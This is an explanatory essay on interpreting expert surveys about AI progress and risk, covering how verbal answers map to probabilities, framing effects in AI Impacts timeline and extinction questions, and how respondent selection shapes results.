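A later study from the institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used the same three scenarios and again asked which one a panel of experts would call the best match. It reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, with economists giving rapid progress 14.0% on average and superforecasters 12.6%. If the economists were forecasting the panel's verdict, and thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not rapid progress occurred, their average credence in rapid progress would be only 5%. If they ignored the panel and gave their own view, it would be 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, leaves out the panel and reports a 14% chance of the scenario "materializing".

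In its spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The institute reported in its headline that most experts expect AGI this century, with a median date of 2050. But the panelists might not agree that AGI is here until years after it arrives, or they might agree before it does.

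The 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree at some point before 2100. An expert who gives that an 80% chance, and thinks that agreement, if it comes, is as likely to come by 2050 as later, gives only a 40% chance of agreement by 2050. On the same assumption, the experts' median date for a 75% chance was 2065. Someone who held all of these median views would give a 50% chance of agreement by the late 2050s.

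## Get from a stated position to a degree of belief

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind language technology, ran among their colleagues in May and June 2022. In it, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. No respondent gave a probability. To turn the 36% into one, a reader has to know how sure people must be before they agree, and that differs from person to person.

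### What the 36% agreed to

The statement has two hedges, "plausible" and "could", so a researcher who agrees with it may be less worried than one who disagrees. Someone who calls anything plausible that she can't rule out may agree even if her credence is only 1%, while someone who keeps the word for things with a good chance of happening may disagree even if his is 20%.

Michael and colleagues let respondents agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option, to make them take a side. They told respondents that "weakly agree" included views as marginal as "depends, leaning positive", and they counted weak agreement as agreement. They didn't count people who found the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. Fewer than 20% of the 327 respondents gave one of these responses on any question, so the share of all respondents who agreed was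 between 29% and 36%.

Respondents' comments show that they read the statement differently. According to a forum summary, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, some had in mind an AI system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and launches weapons. Others said that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues infer that the 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about harm from AI. That may be true of concern in general, but people who disagreed because they found the comparison too strong were answering the question as worded, so their answers are no reason to raise the figure for a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

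Improve the News' *Survey* has the word "Fear" in its full title, "Survey: 36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe". But someone can find an event plausible without fearing it, just as most people find it plausible that their house could burn down without being afraid of it.

Some answers may not be reports of belief. Michael and colleagues suggest reading them as something between beliefs and signals, because a respondent may agree to side with a camp or to challenge what the field takes for granted. Laypeople seem to recognise this distinction. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo report three studies with 1,843 American adults, who attributed different kinds of belief depending on whether the belief mainly tracked the truth or did something else, such as signalling to others.

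### How sure is someone who says "I believe"?

The best-known philosophical answer is the *Lockean thesis*. It holds that a person ought to believe a claim if and only if they have a rational credence (degree of belief) in it at or above some high level. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, distinguishes this rule about what people ought to believe from the *threshold view* that believing a claim is the same as having a credence in it above some threshold. Anyone who converts "I believe X" into "my credence in X is at least 0.5" relies on something like the threshold view.

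Lotteries are a problem for the Lockean thesis, which says that you should believe a claim exactly when your credence in it reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so you should believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If you should also believe whatever follows from your beliefs taken together, you should believe that all 100 tickets will lose, which you know to be false. Raising the threshold to 0.999 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a lottery with 10,000 tickets. A threshold of 1 avoids the problem, but then hardly anyone would count as believing that it will be sunny tomorrow.

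Many defenders of the thesis respond by giving up the rule for combining beliefs. I think survey readers should give it up too, whatever they think of the philosophy.

Someone with a credence of 0.7 in each of three independent claims will agree with each one, yet her credence that all three are true is only 0.34. Similarly, if an author has a credence of 0.99 in each of the 300 independent claims in her book, the chance that it contains no mistakes is about 5%, and she can sensibly write in the preface that it probably contains some.

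Other philosophers keep the rule and conclude that a high credence isn't enough for belief. Jackson discusses an example from Lara Buchak in which your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. You know nothing else about them except that, in this example, men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91, but many people think you shouldn't believe he did, because you have no evidence about him in particular. AI researchers could split in the same way. Two of them might extrapolate a trend and each get a credence of 0.9 that AI will reach some milestone by 2040. One might say "I believe it will", while the other declines to say so because the trend line doesn't show her how anyone would do it.

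On some accounts, the threshold also depends on the context or the stakes, so a researcher could say "I believe X" over lunch but refuse to say it to a parliamentary committee, even though their credence is the same.

People also often use "believe" for quite weak opinions. "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" is a normal thing to say. The philosophers John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre take such sentences as evidence that believing something is little more than finding it likelier than the alternatives. Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that "I believe" often hedges a claim about the weather rather than reporting a state of mind, and that many other English expressions for belief don't pass the tests for weakness. Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, goes further than Hawthorne and his colleagues. He argues that to think something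 is so is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, which can be rational at any credence, however low. In a race of twenty horses, you can rationally think the favourite will win even if its chance is 12%.

A pollster doesn't need to settle this dispute. If competent speakers use "believe" both for a best guess held at 12% and for near certainty, counting the people who believe a claim doesn't show how confident they are in it.

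A "no" is also ambiguous. People usually understand "I don't think she's coming" as "I think she's not coming". A researcher with no opinion who answers no to "Do you think AI will cause a catastrophe?" may therefore appear in a headline as someone who thinks it won't.

### What a threshold share does fix

Pollsters can remove much of this ambiguity by specifying the probability threshold themselves. The formula used earlier for the 38% headline then puts the experts' mean probability between *s* × *t* and *s* + (1 − *s*) × *t*, where *t* is the threshold and *s* is the share of experts who meet it.

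That survey's mean of 9% also limits how worried the 38% can be. The 20% of respondents who answered between 5% and 10% contribute at least one percentage point to the mean, which leaves at most eight points for the 38%. Their own average therefore can't be much above 21%, and only a minority of them could be close to certain of disaster.

In their 2022 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, and that the mean estimate was 14%. A year later, the share had fallen to 38% and the mean to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. A journalist could have reported a sharp fall in concern by citing the share or the mean, or no change by citing the median.

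For the NLP survey, the reader has to guess the threshold. These are the limits on the average credence if 36% agree and everyone uses the same one:

| Credence needed to call the catastrophe "plausible" | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 39% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 42% |
| 50% | 18% | 68% |

Experts may not all use the same threshold. If thresholds vary between 1% and 50%, and 36% of experts hold the view, their average degree of belief could be anywhere from 0.4% to 68%.

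Verbal answers are much easier to convert to probabilities when the pollster defines them with numbers. Grace and colleagues asked whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. They defined "very unlikely" as below 10%, "unlikely" as 10–40%, even odds as 40–60%, "likely" as 60–90% and "very likely" as above 90%. The shares of respondents choosing each answer, in that order, were 26%, 35%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Putting everyone at the bottom of their range gives an average of about 25%, and putting everyone at the top gives about 47%. The gap between these averages is wide, but both are below 50%, so the average respondent thought it more likely than not that users won't know the reasons.

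### Accepting, leaning and defending

The PhilPapers Survey asks philosophers about the main disputes in their field and lets them grade their support for an answer, without asking for a probability. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions. Respondents can accept an answer, lean toward it, be neutral, lean against it or reject it, according to The Point's *Where the Light Is Better*. According to a planning document from PhilPapers, they can do this for several answers to the same question, so the shares for rival answers can add up to more than 100%.

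Adding the first two groups together and reporting that 60% "accept or lean towards" a view discards information. Suppose people accept a view at a credence of 0.9 or more and lean towards it between 0.5 and 0.9. If 10% accept and 50% lean, the average credence is between 0.34 and 0.75. If 50% accept and 10% lean, it is between 0.50 and 0.79. A reader given only the combined 60% could narrow the average only to between 0.30 and 0.80.

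Even an expert who says they accept a view may not believe it. Philosophers disagree with equally able colleagues about nearly everything, and some think this disagreement should leave a person unsure of any controversial view. In that case, Barnett says in *Philosophy Without Belief*, philosophers are irrational to believe their views but seem insincere if they don't. He proposes what he calls insulated reasoning, in which a philosopher sets aside worries such as the fact that others disagree and works through the question. The philosopher can then sincerely hold the view this reasoning favours without having to believe it all things considered.

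Fleisher's *Defense of Endorsement* proposes that researchers can *endorse* a view, which means making a lasting commitment to it, and being ready to argue for it, for the purposes of inquiry. The paper also lists an earlier proposal from Sanford Goldberg, in which a philosopher speculates that a view is true and champions it. These attitudes make sense as a division of labour, because if everyone in a field dropped a minority theory as soon as their credence in it fell below 0.5, the field would never find out whether the theory could have worked.

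Plakias argues that no norm requires authors to believe what they publish, although she thinks most probably do. *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe* replies that an author's doubts often come from weaknesses in the evidence, so an author who defends a claim without mentioning those doubts withholds relevant reasons from the reader. Plakias has also argued that a duty to believe would be unfair to junior philosophers whose views are still unsettled. In response, the paper proposes changing the academic practices that push people to write as if their views were settled.

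The objection to papers that hide their authors' doubts is a good one, but if anything it suggests that such papers are common enough to be worth objecting to. A count of the papers for and against a claim therefore measures what authors chose to defend, which may not be what they believe. A survey does better only if it asks respondents for their own credence. Otherwise, a philosopher who defends a theory but gives it a probability of 0.3 can honestly tick "accept" if she takes the question to be about her research.

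### Own reading or deferential view

Barnett's insulated reasoning points to an ambiguity that affects numerical answers too. Imagine a researcher who studies the arguments about AI risk and arrives at 2%. She then learns that colleagues she respects are at 10% on average, and moves to 6%. If asked "How likely is it?", she could honestly give either the 2%, which is her own reading of the evidence, or the 6%, which is her view after deferring to others.

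The share of experts who think a claim is more likely true than false can change even when their average credence does not. Suppose four experts out of ten have a credence of 0.9 in a claim and the other six have 0.45. The average is 0.63, and 40% of them are above 0.5. If they compare views and each moves halfway towards the average, the four are at 0.765 and the six at 0.54. The average is still 0.63, but all ten are now above 0.5. A newspaper could report a new consensus although nobody had found new evidence about the claim.

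A person who wants advice from one expert should ask for the expert's deferential view, which takes other experts' opinions into account. That view uses more information. A pollster combining many answers should ask for each expert's own reading of the evidence, because with deferential views the pollster would count the same opinions more than once.

Another reason to prefer experts' own readings is that experts can be badly wrong about what their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict how many people would agree with each statement. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. A researcher who deferred to her impression of the field on this question would have moved towards a view that few of her colleagues held.

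It is hard to isolate a respondent's own reading, though, because nobody works out the future of AI from scratch. Someone who designs computer chips may have little to go on except what specialists tell her. It is probably best to ask each respondent for her own reading before she sees anyone else's answer, and then for her overall view. The pollster can combine the own readings and use the overall views to see how far people defer. Michael and colleagues told respondents to "choose the answer that best reflects your views", which could mean either.

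### How exact is a stated 10%?

Asking for numbers removes the guesswork about thresholds, but people don't report their credences exactly. A researcher whose credence is about 8% will probably write 5% or 10%, and that choice decides whether she is counted in the 38%.

When people give round answers, small differences in wording also matter. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues write that up to 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Later they describe the same 51% as giving a "greater than 10%" chance. The second description can't be right, because if more than half the answers to that question were above 10%, the median would be too, and none of the medians was. If many people answered exactly 10%, the share above 10% could be well below 51%.

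An answer of 50% needs particular care. In the 1990s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people asked for a probability often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Even a few such answers can distort the average for an unlikely event. If the mean answer is 9%, and 5% of respondents said 50% because they had no idea, the mean without them would be 6.8%.

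The question format also affects the answers of people who have no idea. In the question behind the 38%, someone with no idea might well give each of the five outcomes 20%, and would then be counted as seeing at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Words such as "likely" are even less precise. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates in the 1950s, helped write a report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". He meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

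### Do researchers who say 10% mean it?

Many people object that the respondents can't mean the extinction figures they give, because anyone who really saw a 10% chance that their field would destroy humanity would surely stop working in it, or at least talk about little else.

One researcher leaving the field barely changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 10% and 100,000 researchers contribute to it equally. If one of them resigns and nobody replaces her, the risk falls by one in a million. Few people would give up a career for that if they considered only their own safety. Someone who cared equally about all eight billion people would have a much stronger reason to leave, since she could expect to save 8,000 lives. But most people don't show such equal concern in the rest of their lives, and a researcher may also expect her employer to replace her within weeks.

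Some researchers stay at AI companies because they think they can reduce the danger. Evan Hubinger, who gave the estimate of "more than 10%", works on alignment at Anthropic, the company that Jacob Coxon left. It would be odd to take Coxon's departure as a sign that only he meant what he said.

Others expect the benefits to outweigh the danger. In the NLP survey, 23% of respondents agreed both that a catastrophe was plausible and that the field's future impact would be good. But those who expected a good impact were less likely to find a catastrophe plausible (32%) than those who doubted that the impact would be good (60%).

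A better test is a question in which nobody has to act alone. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 39% wanted faster progress. This is a mild response for a group whose mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome is 9%. But 70% thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Anyone could check whether the respondents who answered 10% or more also want slower progress, because everyone in the survey received the question about extremely bad outcomes and the anonymised data are public.

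A stronger form of the objection is that the researchers may be sincere but had no credence in extinction until someone asked for one. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Many of the rest may find extinction too speculative to think about, and write down 5% because they have to give a number. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which could reflect a steady view but could equally be what people write for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

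Pollsters could check whether respondents have a settled degree of belief by asking them the same question again a month later. A researcher who says 10% in June and 1% in July, with no news in between, probably didn't have one either time.

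## Check how far the wording moved the answers

To find out how far answers depend on the wording, a pollster can run a *split-sample test*, dividing respondents at random, giving each group a different version of the question and comparing the results. Random division makes the groups alike on average in seniority, nationality, optimism and everything else, so any gap too large to be chance must come from the wording. By contrast, repeating a question a month later shows whether people's answers are steady over time.

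How large a gap chance can produce depends on the size of the groups. If groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people would give the same share *p* under the same wording, then in about 19 comparisons out of 20 their shares will differ by less than

2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

For two groups of 650 people and a share near one half, that is 5.5 percentage points.

A larger gap shows that the wording mattered, but the respondents may still have answered sensibly. If one version asks about the next decade and the other about the next century, the answers should differ. A *framing effect* is a difference caused by how a question is worded rather than by what it asks, so a reader has to compare the meanings of the two versions as well as the answers.

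Some changes of wording don't affect the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. It explained the term with four examples to half of the respondents, and added a fifth, about bias in AI systems, for the other half. Grace and colleagues found that the extra example made no difference. Other changes of wording in the same survey moved the answers by decades.

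### 17 years or 34

AI Impacts asked about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two formats. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The pooled answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years for the first group and within 34 years for the second.

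This is close to a pure framing effect. Someone who sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should produce that pair of numbers whichever half of it the pollster supplies. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

| Question about HLMI | Median answer |
| --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
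| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The people who named years put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20 years. The people who named chances put the same levels at 10 and 40 years, twice as long.

The effect went in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and it also appears for single jobs. Among respondents asked to name a year, about 85% put a 50% chance of automating retail sales jobs at 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for the chance of automation by 2043, the median answer was 50%, so only about half gave a chance that high or higher.

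Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The numbers supplied in the question may well steer people's answers. A respondent who has to name a year for a 90% chance must picture a time when HLMI is nearly certain, while one given three dates can write 10%, 30% and 50% next to them without thinking about near-certainty. AI Impacts could test this by offering 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If people still wrote 10%, 30% and 50%, they would be filling in a pattern more than reporting a belief.

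Wording distorts comparisons over time less, as long as it stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the pooled date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the formats, but it still looks real, because even the format that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

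### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked about full automation in two different sets of words. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL, the full automation of labor, exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do any of them better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The years for a 50% chance were far apart in every round:

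| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it two or three generations later. With 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL in 2023, chance can't explain this. The cause is harder to identify because the two sets of questions differed in several ways.

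One possibility is that respondents had different events in mind. After testing the questions on people, Grace and colleagues suggest that some may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction. The explanation about physical work gets little support from another question, which asked respondents to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by scientists (77) and health professionals (56). Building trades were not in the top five, although respondents thinking about the limits of robots would probably have named them more often than computing jobs.

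The preambles also differed, in that only the HLMI preamble included the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for wars and collapses. In the original analysis, FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051, when HLMI is a little above 50%. If the two were the same event and disruption explained the whole difference, respondents would have to put the chance of avoiding a disruption until then at no more than 0.2/0.5, or 40%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers see at least a 60% chance of a disaster that large by 2051, but the preamble may account for a few years of the gap.

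The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would take a long time to automate and estimated a date for that too. Full automation requires automating every occupation, and these respondents had just considered one of the hardest. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first and may have imagined a typical task instead of the hardest one. If so, the later FAOL date is the more carefully considered, although picturing a hard case vividly can also make people too pessimistic.

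AI Impacts could settle much of this with two more random splits. Half of the FAOL group could answer the question about full automation before the questions about single occupations, and half of the HLMI group could answer without reading the preamble. Until somebody does this, we can't tell how much of the 69-year gap comes from framing and how much from a real difference in what people were predicting.

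Grace and colleagues also asked a question that did not require respondents to give a date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that pace, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). This is only weak support for the earlier date, because a single area should reach human level before all of them do.

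### Extinction in three wordings

The three versions of the 2023 extinction question all asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they named different causes and periods:

| Cause and period | Answers | Share at 10% or above | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 51% | 10% |
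| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

The lower share for the next 100 years makes sense, because a disaster within a century is less likely than a disaster at any time. The 6-point gap between the first and third rows is also larger than chance would normally produce.

The second row is odd because the narrower event got the higher figures. One person who answered that way would be contradicting herself, but different people answered the two questions, and one group may have included more worried people. The gap is about 4 points, and chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 5 between groups of this size. But the medians for these two questions were in the same order in 2022, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

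The other explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked a second group for the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher figure, although any flood caused by a California earthquake is also a flood in North America.

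The medians make the difference look larger than it is. Many people answer exactly 5% or 10%, so the median stays at 5% until half of the group answers 10% or above, and then it jumps to 10%. Here that share went from 47% to 51%, so a headline saying that the risk doubles when researchers think about losing control would rest on about four respondents in every hundred.

Almost all respondents also answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, where 38% gave 10% or more. This should have been the highest of the four figures, because the question assumes that HLMI will exist and counts every extremely bad outcome, but it was the lowest. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% between five outcomes, so each point for disaster had to come from another outcome. Another is that the extinction questions came at the end of the survey, when many people had already rated other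 dangers from AI. Some respondents may also not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Because the same people answered both questions, anyone with the public data can count how many contradicted themselves.

### 5% or one in 15 million

The gap was far larger among members of the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of global catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median graduate gave humanity a 5% chance of going extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance of doing so because of AI.

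In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample a list of known chances. A coin lands tails 1 time in 2, the lifetime chance of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. Participants then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction overall and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier answer of 5% is 750,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million.

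The institute changed the format and added the examples together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. A commenter on the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suspected the format, since people mostly see odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. The examples probably mattered too, because the median answer is very close to the odds in the one about the newborn president. People may have looked for a familiar rare event and given extinction similar odds.

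Neither figure deserves much trust. If the risk stayed constant at 1 in 15 million every 78 years, humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about one million. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

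Katja Grace doubts that AI researchers would also drop from 5% to one in millions, and gives several reasons in the FAQ from AI Impacts. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or much more, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny chances. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. She adds that she knows of only one case of the effect.

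The first argument is weak because the graduates did what Grace finds hard to imagine, giving a median of 5% in one format and one in millions in the other. They probably had no "real guess" to round. The argument about researchers who had thought more is better, since they are the most likely to have seen examples of small probabilities before, but it isn't decisive, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it.

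The effect is therefore probably smaller among researchers. They work with numbers every day, and someone who has settled on 10% can easily convert it to 1 in 10. Practised forecasters also give very low percentages when asked for them. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. But some researchers may have barely considered the matter and write 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely", in which case their answers may not distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.1% chance. An AI Impacts survey that asked half of its respondents for odds, alongside the same examples, would show how many researchers do this.

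### One worry and many probabilities

People often compare the AI Impacts figures with those from a University College London survey published in March 2026. In that survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their greatest worry about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

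Part of the difference comes from how the team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 of them by hand and gave each up to three labels. They labeled 3.4% "existential risk", 4.0% "alignment and control", and 1.0% "disempowerment". The AI Impacts questions cover disempowerment and, in one version, loss of control. Depending on how far the labels overlap, between 4.0% and 8.4% of the answers had at least one of the three. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason.

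The two surveys can both be right, even though 8.4% is far from 38%. Suppose that 45% of the London respondents would also have given extinction or something similar a chance of at least 10%. Then only about one in 13 of them had to choose existential risk as their main worry to produce the 3.4%, and fewer than one in five had to choose one of the three related worries to produce the 8.4%. The rest could be more worried about something that is already happening.

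The AI Impacts respondents seem to think this way. When 1,345 of them rated eleven possible dangers over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. So the survey that produced the 38% to 51% also found, much as the London team did, that researchers were more concerned about misinformation than about runaway AI.

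We shouldn't attribute the whole gap to the wording, because this wasn't a split-sample test. The teams surveyed different people, recruited them in different ways, and did so eight months apart. The London answers still contain a little information about belief. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5% of the respondents who consider AGI inevitable, compared with 1% of those who don't.

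### Does asking about extinction inflate the answers?

All of the AI Impacts questions on extinction mention it outright, and some researchers object to that. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

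Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. In the FAQ, she adds that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey's first mention of extinction.

The 2023 results are evidence against the complaint about assuming HLMI. The question with that assumption drew the lowest share, 38%, while the three without it drew 41%, 47% and 51%. Dietterich is right that a reader shouldn't quote an answer to a conditional question as if it were unconditional, but the assumption doesn't seem to have pushed the figures up here. Van Erven's remedy might even raise them, since the version that came closest to naming a mechanism drew the highest figures, and the flood experiment suggests the same effect.

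It is harder to dismiss the more general complaint that asking about extinction makes people take it more seriously. This fits what the Forecasting Research Institute says about unlikely events. The split-sample tests can't measure this effect, because every version contained the word "extinction". A pollster could test for it by asking for the probabilities of various sizes of the world population in 2100, including zero. Without such a test, the range from 38% to 51% is a lower limit on how much the wording could matter.

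Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would rather fund people to do one. Grace likewise calls her own figures rough estimates that need more dedicated work. They disagree mainly about whether rough estimates are worth publishing in the meantime. Such estimates are worth publishing if readers also see how much the wording can change them.

### What to do about a gap

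A writer can at least report the range. "Between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" is no harder to read than a sentence with one number. Writers rarely do this for timelines. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both.

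He therefore prefers a single forecast based on both questions. He pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, includes both formats, and takes the median of the individual timelines. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates without the 50% date, so that readers see a range instead of a single year.

Merging the answers from the two question formats is clearly right, because both formats ask about the same event. Merging HLMI and FAOL is a judgement call, and Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that it is an improvement. If respondents had two different events in mind, the merged date of 2073 is not their forecast for either one. He concedes that a purist could call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. He replies that nobody objects to merging the formats,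 although their answers are also far apart.

Among the extinction questions, the version about the next 100 years covers a different event, so its answers don't belong in an average with the others. The answers to the other two versions need correcting, because a disaster from any cause must be at least as likely as one through loss of control. A reader can raise the 5% for a disaster from any cause, lower the 10% for one through loss of control, or do a little of both. Anything from 5% to 10% is a defensible estimate of the median researcher's view of the broader event.

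The uncertainty should then be wider than the survey's own error bars. If a pollster averages *k* wordings of one question, whose answers vary with a standard deviation of *w*, and *n* people with a standard deviation of *d* answer in total, the variance of the average is roughly

*w*²/*k* + *d*²/*n*

Adding respondents shrinks only the second term. The two HLMI formats gave 17 and 34 years, so *w* is about 12 years and the first term alone leaves a standard error of about 8.5 years. Both estimates are rough because they come from only two formats. AI Impacts nearly quadrupled its number of respondents between 2022 and 2023, which visibly narrowed the confidence band around its forecast. That band covers chance variation in who answered, and it would have been just as narrow if every respondent had received the format that gave 17 years.

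## Check who was asked and who answered

A pollster chooses the people as well as the words, and the choice of people alone can decide whether most "experts" hold a view. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the median answers, with the ranges that chance leaves open:

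| Group | Median | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

Whether most experts see at least a 1% chance depends on who counts as an expert. The answer is no for the superforecasters, at least half of whom answered 0.38% or less, and yes for every other group, where at least half answered 2% or more.

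Some of these gaps are more certain than others. The superforecasters' interval lies entirely below those of the nuclear and biological experts and the general experts. The AI experts' interval is so wide that they may be no more worried than the nuclear and biological experts. Only 15 general experts took part, compared with 88 superforecasters.

People who work to reduce the risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a meeting on the subject. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, the median answer of AI researchers in 2023. The question was broader than the tournament's, because it included disempowerment and causes other than AI, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10%. The choice of guests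 also made a high figure likely, because people rarely build a career around a risk they consider negligible.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Recruiting people from both sides is a good way to study a disagreement, but it means the share of participants who were worried reflects only whom the institute chose.

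### Experts in what?

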